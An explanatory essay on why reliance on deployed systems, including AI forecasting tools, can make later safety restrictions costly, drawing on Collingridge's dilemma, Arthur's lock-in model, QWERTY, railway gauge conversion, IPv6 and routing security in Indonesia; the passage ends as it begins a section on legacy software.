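# When Dependence on a System Rules Out Later Safety Restrictions

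## What it means for dependence to rule out a later restriction

Organisations often build an AI system into their work before anyone knows what limits it will need. By the time someone discovers a danger, staff, customers and other software may rely on the system, and a limit that would have been easy to impose at the start may now be very hard to impose. Technology policy scholars have argued about this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to cars, chemicals and power stations. It now arises for AI in trading, supply chains and military planning.

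A hypothetical pharmacy chain hands its stock ordering to a forecasting system. The forecasts are good, and the chain dismisses the planners who used to place the orders. Three years later, it learns that the system sometimes cancels large orders for medicines that no other shop stocks, and that patients go without. The obvious restriction is to have a person approve every large cancellation, but the people who could tell a sensible cancellation from a bad one have left.

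Amazon moved partly in the same direction. Under a programme named Hands off the Wheel, it shifted demand forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation to algorithms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). Managers could at first override the algorithms easily, but later they had to justify doing so and grew reluctant. Senior executives set high targets for the share of decisions made without human involvement, as TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* recounts, and some interventions needed a category manager's approval. The outcome differs from the pharmacy's, though. Amazon says it aimed to free people to build new products. Ralf Herbrich, who led machine-learning work there, told TheWrap that managers now needed to be able to work out which inputs had caused the algorithm's errors. Amazon's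 account of its own motives should be treated with some caution, and the 2018 article does mention departures and a rare round of layoffs. Still, people who can diagnose a forecasting system can also help to limit it, so heavy automation does not have to lead to the pharmacy's outcome.

### Use, dependence and four meanings of "infeasible"

An organisation uses a system when the system does part of its work, and depends on it when that work would fail or badly degrade without it. Two organisations may run the same forecasting program, but only one depends on it because the other has kept a fallback, which is a tested way of doing the work without the system. An organisation can depend on a system that isn't very capable. Many of the systems in question are narrow AI, meaning that they do a bounded task, such as forecasting demand or ranking targets, even if the underlying model is broad.

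A retrofit is a safeguard added to a system already in use, such as a software check that holds back large cancellations. A restriction is a rule that limits what a system in use may do. For example, a regulator might forbid the pharmacy's system to cancel any medicine orders. The most severe restriction is withdrawal, which means removing the whole system, as when the Pentagon set out in 2026 to remove one AI supplier from its systems. Rule-makers must also decide how to treat the installed base, which is all the copies already in use when the rule is introduced. Exempting those copies is called grandfathering.

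Dependence on a system does not by itself make it impossible to restrict the system later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people who hand decisions to a machine have not necessarily lost control, since they may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The paper covers far worse outcomes than missing medicines, but the same test applies here.

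Someone who calls a late restriction infeasible may mean any of four things:

- It is technically impossible. No engineer knows how to make the forecasting system respect the limit and still work.
- It is too slow. Engineers could do it in two years, and the harm will come in one.
- It costs more than the harm. The chain could hire and train new planners next month, at a price far above the damage that the bad cancellations do.
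- Someone with power blocks it. The limit is practicable and worth its price, and the firms that would lose by it have enough influence to stop it.

Claims that a restriction is too expensive, too slow or technically impossible need different evidence, but people sometimes confuse them. A supplier that objects to the price of a restriction has an incentive to call it technically impossible. Extra money may fix slowness, but not a problem that engineers cannot solve.

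### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the problem its best-known form in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, changing the car's design or use would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but change is very difficult.

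Writers who use the dilemma disagree about how strong it is. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) presents it as the claim that a technology is too entrenched to change by the time its consequences are certain. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, says Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable. It adds that AI makes the problem worse, because firms deploy it continuously in critical sectors and may recognise the damage only after it is serious. Collingridge's own sentence, which Croy quotes in full, describes control as difficult "and not rarely impossible", which allows for many cases where late control is hard but possible.

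Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction. Collingridge thought this could not work. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and held that people decide about new technologies under ignorance, meaning they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone give each one a probability. So he worked on the other half of the problem, how to choose technologies that stay easy to change. Genus and Stirling complain that many authors cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his argument. The rest is more useful to anyone already running a system.

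Entrenchment was his word for the way other things adapt to a technology, so that changing it means changing them too. The pharmacy's lorries come to run on the forecasting system's timetable, and suppliers plan production around its orders. After a few years, a limit on the system is also a change for the lorries and the suppliers. (The economist W. Brian Arthur later modelled a related process, lock-in.)

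Control cost is the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. Where nobody can know it in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, since a mistake then wastes less money. He uses the term slightly inconsistently. In one passage that Croy quotes, high control costs are the price of having a controllable system in the first place, which makes them more like a payment made in advance than the cost of correcting a mistake. The first meaning is the one that matters for a system already in use.

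A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and can undo its effects at little expense. Genus and Stirling interpret controllability more widely, as how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can redirect a whole line of development. The pharmacy might be able to correct one bad cancellation by telephone but have no power over how its industry orders medicines.

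Flexibility means keeping other technical options open. Many small units give more flexibility than a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure, but they lose the large units' economies of scale. Collingridge also valued insensitivity to error, meaning that people can find and fix mistakes quickly and that being wrong is little worse than being right. Ordering too much shampoo, for example, is far less harmful than running out of a cancer drug.

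The least familiar of his ideas is the hedging circle, which he found in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the generous forecast looks correct. Throughout, large stations seem a safer choice than smaller-scale generation or energy saving. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a comparable loop for AI, in which firms need still more AI to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace, until switching it off would cut off people's livelihoods. That is a forecast about whole economies, but an outsider can check whether a given firm is caught in such a loop by looking at what its staff can still do without the system.

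Competition also makes correction harder, because rivals racing to improve one technology stop exploring others. Dogmatism among experts has the same effect. Large organisations commission these experts' work, and the experts tend to be too optimistic about the organisations' technology. Collingridge also worried about scale, because projects with long lead times, large units and heavy capital needs are slow to change when they go wrong. He traced this problem through system-built high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

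He therefore recommends deciding in small steps, avoiding decisions that can't be divided that way, keeping more than one technology in use, and preferring designs that tolerate mistakes. He also recommends continuing to scrutinise a technology after it has become entrenched, with rival experts arguing in the open and each interest group involved holding a veto. A pharmacy chain that took this advice would probably have automated one region first and kept some of its planners.

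### Objections to the dilemma and to the remedies

Croy thinks the advice is impossible to follow when it matters. Corrigibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced the monitoring of air pollution, because nobody foresaw the pollution or could measure it. If early prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, so is any early estimate of what corrigibility is worth, and the mistakes it guards against might turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy would therefore drop the claim that prediction is impossible. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, and many technologies fall somewhere in between. Croy thinks developers should pursue some corrigible options without requiring every option to be corrigible.

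This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe for much of narrow AI. For example, ordinary foresight is enough to know that an ordering system will sometimes order wrongly.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge contrasted early with late without being very specific about either. He stated the dilemma only in terms of factual knowledge about consequences. And he placed the people who control a technology outside it, as an engineer stands outside a machine tool. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much research now has a practical purpose from the beginning, so people can debate the intentions behind a technology before its consequences appear, and researchers can help steer it from within. They also note that Collingridge criticised the dilemma himself, and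 that his criteria, if taken seriously, might end new technology altogether.

Their point about time is especially relevant to AI. A supplier may replace a forecasting model several times a year, while the contracts, delivery schedules and habits around it stay the same. The pharmacy's three-month-old model can be easy to alter even though the three-year-old arrangement around it is not. Whether it is "too late" to restrict the system therefore depends on which part is to change.

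Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge, and their objections are mostly political. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but he never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against stronger interests. His preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that seem to call for urgent, large-scale change. They also prefer to speak of care and accountability, because the word "control" suggests a machine with a lever. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* adds that the dilemma identifies a problem of timing without explaining why the necessary knowledge fails to arrive. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, rejects the idea of solving the dilemma, because anyone who looks for a solution is already treating the future as an object of design. That is a serious objection to the ambitions of technology assessment,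 but it has less bearing on whether a particular limit is still feasible.

### Risks that came under control late

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that experience refutes the strictest form of the dilemma, in which an established technology can never be brought under control. Regulation usually lags and then catches up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Advocates of control tend to lose the first round or two. Then the activity grows and its harm becomes harder to deny, while engineers demonstrate workable remedies that make it harder to exaggerate the cost of control. Few technologies can have been more entrenched than American coal-fired power stations, yet in figures that Parson cites, yearly deaths from their pollution fell from 23,600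 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

Parson explains why cases differ by looking separately at what people know about a risk and what means they have of controlling it. The first three types below have caused less trouble than the last three.

| Type of case | Knowledge of the risk | Means of control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good, since the flows of material and energy are known | Adequate, after political fights | Pollutants from combustion |
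| Precaution built into equipment and routines | Weak, since failures are rare and complex | Strong: few operators, technically competent, and little opposition to strict control | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Extreme risk from scientific research | Very weak | Very strong, through public funding and moratoria | Early recombinant DNA work, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Disputed at first | Weak, since the activity is already widespread | Smog, ozone depletion, acid rain |
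| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak, since behaviour is hard to foresee | Weak, since users are many and scattered | Smartphones and driving, climate engineering |
| Weakly defined technology | Weak, since one name covers many activities | Weak, since rules miss their target or are easy to evade | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology |

Cases where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm bear most directly on late restriction, because the product was often already in large-scale use. Control came slowly, amid sincere scientific disagreement and a good deal of advocacy presented as scientific disagreement, but Parson reports that these problems have gradually come under control, with varying success. Nuclear power and aviation are weaker evidence because they show that precaution works when it is part of an industry's equipment and habits, not that a limit can be imposed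 on an industry that never planned for one. Regulators also made cars cleaner without taking them away, so successful retrofits are little evidence of whether a product can be withdrawn.

Parson also cautions that catching up late counts as success only where natural systems can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses in the meantime. He adds that a few decades without a catastrophe may be too short a time to judge the risk of a rare one, and that the research that went ahead may have avoided disaster only by luck.

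Parson lists AI among the weakly defined technologies, and others who write about AI governance see the same difficulty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas, describes him as sceptical of bans on AI techniques because it is hard to match techniques to identifiable harms. Maas would aim rules at capabilities instead. The difficulty is smaller when a system does one bounded job. The pharmacy's problem is more like exhaust fumes than like "AI" in general, because missing medicines are easy to count and an auditor can trace them to particular cancellations. A general-purpose model with thousands of different uses still fits Parson's category of weakly defined technologies.

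### Weighing a restriction against its cost

Of the four meanings of "infeasible", the claim that a limit would cost more than the harm is the easiest to put into numbers. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented figures, and none of the authors above proposes it. Restrict the system if

yearly harm averted × years > daily loss × days until a substitute works + conversion cost.

The daily loss is what the organisation and its customers lose each day without the system. The conversion cost covers the substitute, including retraining. Suppose the pharmacy chain's system does £50 million of harm a year and would otherwise run for ten more years, so removing it averts £500 million of harm. Each day without it costs £2 million, a substitute takes 90 days, and conversion costs £100 million. The total is £180 million plus £100 million, or £280 million, which is less than the harm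 averted, so the chain should restrict the system. If the substitute takes 360 days, the total rises to £820 million, which is more than the harm averted, so the chain should not restrict it.

With these figures, restriction stops being worthwhile at 200 days. A fallback in the chain would change this. If a few remaining planners could do enough of the work by hand to halve the daily loss, the 360-day case would cost £460 million, and restriction would be worthwhile again.

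The rule as stated assumes that the system stops today, but often it can keep running while engineers build the substitute. In the 360-day case, the chain would then accept nearly one more year of harm, avert about £450 million of harm over the remaining nine years, and pay only the £100 million for conversion. Dependence on this scale rules out an immediate shutdown but leaves withdrawal by a set date quite feasible, provided that the harm in the meantime is bearable and the chain keeps to the date.

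The calculation doesn't capture everything that matters. If a substitute is technically impossible, the loss from a restriction has no upper limit. A yearly average is a poor measure of a small chance of catastrophe. Political obstruction can defeat a restriction that the calculation clearly supports, because the patients bear the harm while the chain bears the loss from the restriction, and the chain may have lobbyists when the patients do not. Collingridge also thought nobody could estimate the yearly harm early on. By the time someone can estimate it with confidence, the daily loss has usually had years to grow.

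A high daily loss from switching the system off also reflects real benefit. At £2 million a day, the system is worth about £730 million a year to the chain and its customers, against £50 million of harm, so managers may well be right to keep it on when they have nothing to replace it. But part of that loss may come from the dismissal of the planners rather than the quality of the forecasts. If the system beats human planners by only £500,000 a day, the other £1.5 million of the daily loss arises because nobody is left to do the work.

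## Why shared standards are hard to change once many people use them

The pharmacy chain could add an approval step for large cancellations without consulting anyone outside, but changing the data format of its orders would be harder because every wholesaler has to read that format. Wholesalers support the format that most pharmacies use, and new pharmacies choose the format that most wholesalers support. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Increasing returns are one source of what Collingridge called entrenchment, and a simple model can quantify how much harder a change becomes with each new user.

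### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Here they can stand for two order formats. Each user keeps the old equipment until it wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Users know how much they would gain from each technology at that moment, and they choose the better one.

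Users come in two types, in equal numbers. If nobody had chosen yet, R users would prefer A and S users would prefer B. Each technology also gains value with every earlier adopter. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, let a and b be the natural values of A and B to an S user, and let s be the value that each earlier adopter adds. An S user then gets

a + s × n_A from choosing A, and b + s × n_B from choosing B.

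So the S user picks A, despite naturally preferring B, when

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s.

Only the lead matters, not the total number of users. The same reasoning gives the lead for B at which R users abandon A.

Nobody knows in what order the old equipment will wear out, so Arthur treats each arriving user as equally likely to be type R or type S. At first R users choose technology A and S users choose B, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival. Eventually one technology gets far enough ahead that even the users who naturally prefer the other choose it. From then on every new user picks the same technology, which widens its lead. This is lock-in, when users stay with a technology because each would lose more than they gained by leaving.

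Suppose S users value technology B at 10 more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. A lead of 20 users cancels B's advantage, so once A leads by more than 20, S users choose A as well. If R users prefer A just as strongly, they switch to B once B leads by more than 20. Each technology then has an even chance, and it takes a little over 400 choices on average for one to win. If the R users' preference were three times as strong, A would win about three times in four. Someone who knew every payoff could calculate these odds but could not predict which technology would win.

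Suppose format A becomes the standard, and a regulator then discovers that it doesn't record the units of a dose. The regulator puts a safety charge on each new user of A, hoping to move people to B.

| A's lead over B | Charge needed to send new S users to B | Charge needed to send new R users to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | More than 10 |
| 20 | Any charge at all | More than 20 |
| 100 | More than 40 | More than 60 |
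| 1,000 | More than 490 | More than 510 |

At a lead of 100, A's users add 50 to its value. B has a natural advantage of 10, so the charge has to exceed 40 before anyone chooses B. At a lead of 1,000, A's users add 500, and the charge has to exceed 490. A charge of 15 would have sent everybody to B at the beginning, but at a lead of 100 it changes nobody's choice.

Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), describes the outcome as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". A large charge would still work in the model. With a lead of 100, a charge above 60 would send every new user to B, and after a little over 120 of them had joined, B would be far enough ahead to keep its lead without the charge. With a lead of 1,000, the regulator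 would have to keep the charge above 510 while more than a thousand users joined. Meanwhile, the people joining B would be using a format that few wholesalers read.

The charge also applies only to new users. Existing users would keep sending orders without dose units until their equipment wore out, unless the regulator made them change too. If it did, they would face a switching cost, which is everything spent or lost in moving from one system to another, including retraining and interrupted work.

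The model probably overstates the problem for many technologies. Some become more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does once builders have used the best dam sites, and Arthur expected such technologies to share a market with their rivals. For others, extra users eventually stop adding value. If the hundredth user of format A were the last to add any value, the charge needed to make S users choose an unused B would stay just above 40, however many people joined later. Arthur also assumed that users cannot wait, that they ignore what later users will do, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. His critics focused on these assumptions.

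### Safeguards that keep the old standard working

The regulator could instead keep everyone on format A and add a dose-unit field that older software skips. This compatible retrofit lets people who have upgraded keep working with people who have not.

Arthur did not analyse this case, but his payoffs show why it is so much easier. Suppose the new field costs each user 5. A pharmacy that adds it can still exchange orders with every other user of A, so it keeps all the value those users provide. It therefore only has to weigh 5 against what the field is worth to it, or against the fine for leaving it out, whether the lead is 100 or 1,000.

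A large lead can even help the regulator. At a lead of 1,000, an S user would accept a charge of up to 490 before choosing B, so a compulsory safeguard that costs 5 will drive nobody away. A regulator can still improve a standard that people cannot easily leave, although they may oppose the change politically.

An incompatible retrofit is a safeguard that stops upgraded users from working with those who haven't upgraded. If the dose field made an order unreadable to older software, the safer format would in effect be a new technology B with no users, and whoever adopted it first would lose the most. Some retrofits are partly compatible. For example, a translation program might let the two formats exchange orders, but with added expense and delay.

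Compatibility doesn't guarantee that people will adopt a safeguard. The dose field protects patients only if the wholesaler's software reads it, so it may be worth almost nothing to the first pharmacy that adds it. But that pharmacy risks only 5 and keeps its connection to everyone else.

### The QWERTY dispute

Economists have argued for forty years about how often lock-in keeps people on a bad standard, and much of the argument has been about typewriter keyboards. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) used the keyboard to illustrate path dependence, the influence of early and sometimes accidental choices on which options remain open later.

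Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged his typewriter's keys by trial and error so that its typebars would clash less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873, and by the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Other manufacturers soon found ways to avoid the clashes, and some sold keyboards with more sensible layouts. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

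David attributes this to the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which instructors first taught on Remington's keyboard. Offices got more value from a typewriter if typists already knew its layout, and typists had more reason to learn a layout if many offices used it. Changing a keyboard also became cheaper while retraining typists became more expensive, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists' habits. The pharmacy chain may be in a similar position if it can replace its software in a month but needs a year to retrain its staff.

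As evidence that QWERTY was a bad outcome, David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak helped design. According to them, the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system".

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticised that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they found a copy of the Navy study with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts after several major libraries had failed to locate one. In the study, fourteen typists spent 83 hours retraining on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and gained 28%.

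However, the experimenters measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to remove almost half of the QWERTY group's measured gain. They also found a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had conducted the experiment himself.

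Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, thinks each side is partly right. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred found an advantage of 2 to 6% for Dvorak's layout, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert accepts that retraining would cost more than it would gain. But he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing instruction, so the layout may still be a result of history. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced. On this evidence, QWERTY is a weak example of a harmful standard that people can't escape.

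### Could anyone have corrected the mistake?

The critics' more general contribution was to ask what kind of mistake a standard represents. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Formats A and B were equally good, and the industry happened to settle on A.
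- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. The flaw in format A came to light only after everyone had adopted it.
- **Third degree:** the choice was an avoidable error. People knew, or could have found out, that B was better, and a feasible way of getting to B existed, but they did not take it.

On this scheme, a mistake counts as a market failure only if it is or was remediable, meaning that some feasible arrangement would have produced gains larger than all its costs, including the cost of getting everyone to agree.

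Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable errors in choosing a technology last. In an example from Arthur, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more for every ten earlier users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. B catches up at 30 earlier users, and by 90 it is worth 31 against A's 19. But each newcomer sees that A is worth more today, so nobody ever starts on B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who knew these figures could make money from them. For example, an owner of B could sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss from later ones. An avoidable error can therefore last only if somebody knows enough to correct it but fails to profit from doing so.

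Puffert answers that people usually can't foresee the payoffs. That seems right for new technologies, as Collingridge also held. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call an unforeseeable mistake inefficient. That settles whether the market failed, but a regulator who discovers the missing dose units today needs to know whether a change would be worth its cost from now on. The remediability test helps with that too, because it requires the regulator to count the cost of coordination.

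The argument that profit will lead the owner of a better standard to get people to switch is less convincing when the improvement is in safety. Typists would pay for a faster keyboard, but the owner of a safer order format may find nobody to charge if the benefit goes to patients who never see it.

Britain's small coal wagons are probably a better example of a costly standard than QWERTY. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other owners kept their small wagons. Regulation required the railways to carry these at set rates or compensate their owners, and a railway would save little until it had replaced a large proportion of them. The problem was fixed quickly once the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World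 War. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law earlier, so even this case doesn't quite pass the test for an avoidable error. Still, the obstacle was the ownership of the old wagons, since engineers had known for decades how to build bigger ones.

### The railway conversion of 1886

Users can sometimes change an incompatible standard very quickly, as they did with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways where he gained his early experience. According to Puffert, most engineers have since favoured a wider gauge, but connecting lines nearly always copied their neighbours. By the 1880s almost all American railways outside the South used Stephenson's gauge, while about three-quarters of Southern track was 5 feet wide.

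Workers had to unload goods crossing between the two systems or use an adapter. The most common adapter was a steam hoist, which lifted each wagon so workers could exchange its wheels. This took only a few minutes for one wagon but much longer for a train, and it required yards full of spare wheel sets. The mismatched wagons also had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

The Southern railways stopped their trains on 30 May 1886. Over 36 hours, beginning early the next morning, workers narrowed 13,000 miles of track to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the national standard for trains to run on both. *The Days They Changed the Gauge* describes how workers had hammered in the inside spikes at the new width well in advance, so that they had to move only one rail during the changeover.

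Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, points out that these railways were running a cartel. The Southern Railway and Steamship Association fixed prices and divided traffic among its members. They could use it to agree on a conversion date, and its control of prices let them recover the expense of converting. Gross examined 52 routes and found that freight moved from steamships to railways after the conversion, especially over shorter distances. However, the railways kept the savings instead of lowering prices, and total shipments showed no increase attributable to the change through 1890.

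The cartel may not have been essential. Several other American regions had already converted to Stephenson's gauge without it, and Puffert attributes the national standard partly to cooperation between independent companies. But in every case the railways were joining the larger network, so each mile of track became more useful as soon as they converted it. Moving the rest of the country to the Southern gauge would have been much harder. A regulator who wants people to leave a dominant standard for a safer but less common one faces that harder kind of change, so the success of the 1886 conversion gives only limited reason for optimism.

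Many railways never managed even the easier change. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's track, a price that has kept the country on a different gauge from France.

### IPv6, an incompatible replacement

The internet is a slower example. Every device needs an address to send and receive data, and the Internet Protocol sets the form of those addresses. IPv4, the version in general use since the 1980s, allows about four billion of them. By 1990 engineers could see that this would not be enough. Huston (2025) recalls in *How We Measure* that in 1994 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, decided on a new version, IPv6, that would make addresses four times as long and change as little else as possible.

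Even these small changes made the two versions incompatible, so a device with only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Networks therefore have to run both, an arrangement called dual stack, and nobody can safely switch off IPv4 until everyone else has IPv6. Huston writes that few people expected to still be in the middle of this transition thirty years later.

IPv6 lets the internet keep growing, but each network has to pay for its own conversion. An established operator with plenty of IPv4 addresses gets little in return, because IPv6 offers its customers nothing new except longer addresses. Operators also had a cheaper option in network address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address. This delayed the shortage and the reason to convert. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains that older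 providers wanted to get the most out of equipment they had already bought. Newer companies, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, could save money by building on IPv6 from the start.

Google's measurements first showed more than half of its users connecting over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, when the share reached 50.10%. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that the share was 49.56% nine months earlier. The share was 73% in France and 72% in India, but only 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. APNIC, which weights its results by each country's number of internet users, put the worldwide figure at 42% in April.

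APNIC argues that this slow progress isn't a failure, since thousands of independent companies had to make their own investments and most had no reason to hurry. That is fair, because the internet kept working in the meantime. But the same schedule would be too slow for a safeguard against a harm expected within a few years. Half of Google's users now have IPv6, but they still need a way to reach IPv4-only services, so IPv4 can't be withdrawn yet.

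### Routing security, a compatible addition

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and by default they accept each other's announcements without verifying them. A network can therefore attract another network's traffic by announcing that network's addresses as its own. Some operators do this by mistake, and others do it deliberately, which engineers call a hijack.

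APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) describes the two parts of the remedy. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record, called a route origin authorisation, naming the network that may announce the block. Other networks then check announcements against these records and discard any that conflict with them, a process called route origin validation. The old protocol stays in place, so a network that checks can still exchange traffic with one that doesn't. An address holder who publishes a correct record loses no connections.

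By February 2026, valid records covered 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Another 37.7% had no record, and 2.0% conflicted with one. But APNIC found that only 26.6% of the points it measured used these records to filter routes.

APNIC attributes this gap to a difference in risk. Publishing a record is easy and protects the publisher's own addresses. Filtering mainly protects other people's addresses, and a network that filters may cut off its own customers if a record contains an error. Each operator can therefore have good reason to wait, even when all of them would be safer if everyone filtered. The problem is smaller than it looks, though, because a few large carriers carry much of a country's traffic, and the measured rate for the whole country can rise quickly when they begin to filter.

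Origin validation also leaves a weakness. It checks where a route begins but not the networks it passes through, so an attacker can announce a false path that ends at the right place. A newer measure addresses this by having each network publish a signed list of its providers. Others can then reject paths that contradict those lists. In January 2026 only about 0.5% of networks had published one, as APNIC (2026) reported in a review of the previous year, and engineers had not finished the specification. Operators will also have to upgrade their routers' software before the routers can check these lists. (Old software is an obstacle for post-quantum cryptography too, the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.)

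| Measure | What it protects against | Who pays or takes the risk | Does it work with networks that lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Running out of addresses | Every network, which must support two protocols for years | Only through dual stack or translation |
| Route origin records | Nothing alone, but filters depend on them | Address holders, at little cost | Yes |
| Route origin validation | False or mistaken claims to an address | The filtering network, which may drop genuine traffic | Yes |
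| Path validation | Forged paths and leaked routes | Networks that disclose their providers and upgrade their routers | Yes |

Publishing an origin record takes far less work than converting a network to IPv6, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of compatibility. Still, the low rate of filtering and the very low rate of path validation are good evidence that compatibility removes only one obstacle. Adoption still takes money and work, and the people who provide them may not be the ones who benefit.

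### How Indonesia reached 90%

Indonesia appears to show how one organisation can overcome this problem. The Indonesia Internet Exchange, where nearly 800 networks connect at 15 sites to swap traffic, decided to drop every announcement that conflicted with a signed record. APNIC (2026), reporting on a conference session in Jakarta, says the share of Indonesian routes with valid records rose from under 1% in 2021 to over 90% in 2026, and calls the exchange's decision a major "forcing function".

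Coverage did rise, but the refusal cannot explain most of the increase. APNIC's account adds that refusing conflicting routes made sense once coverage had reached 89 to 90%. At that level, a conflict probably meant an error or an attack, so the exchange could discard the route with little danger to legitimate traffic. *Securing The Indonesia Routing Table*, the presentation by Syarif Lumintarjo on which APNIC based its account, charts coverage at 1% in November 2020, 43% in June 2021, 64% in August 2021, 77% in July 2023 and 90% in February 2026. One slide dates the refusal to 2023 and another links it to 89% coverage, but in either case most of the growth came before the refusal.

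Other figures conflict on the timing. IDNIC (2025), from the Indonesian registry that Lumintarjo chairs, puts coverage at 22% in 2020 and 83% in 2025. APNIC's measurements show a jump from 66% to almost 91% in about three months of 2025. That jump came about two years after the refusal if the refusal began in 2023, but before it if the exchange waited until coverage reached 89%. Some operators may have acted because they expected the rule, but these figures cannot show how many.

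The rules of the exchange, IIX, are another reason for doubt. IIX accepts routes with a valid record and drops routes that conflict with one. If a route has no record, IIX falls back on an older registry of routes and can still accept it. An operator who had never published a record could therefore go on without one. The rules gave operators a strong reason to correct bad records but a much weaker one to create new records.

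The registry's own campaign probably did more. It let members create records through the website they already used, emailed them when their routes were unprotected, and added a button for fixing problems directly. Lumintarjo counts 3,918 records from workshops, social media and direct approaches to members. Even so, progress fell short of the registry's aim to pass 90% in 2023 (IDNIC, 2023).

Indonesia's experience therefore supports a narrower claim about late restrictions. Waiting makes it harder to move people to another standard in Arthur's model, but in Indonesia it made enforcement less disruptive, because each new record reduced the amount of legitimate traffic that a strict rule might block. The exchange could also impose its rule on hundreds of networks at once, much as the railway cartel could set one date for the whole South. It does not yet refuse routes that have no record. Lumintarjo's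 slides list those routes as accepted "for now", and such routes still made up about a tenth of Indonesia's IPv4 routes in February 2026.

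## Why old software resists new safeguards

The pharmacy chain's approval step needs no outside agreement, but it may still be hard to add if the ordering program is old. Engineers call old software or hardware a legacy system if it still does essential work and is hard to change or replace. Suppose the program dates from 1985, and a programmer now has to make it hold each large cancellation until somebody approves it.

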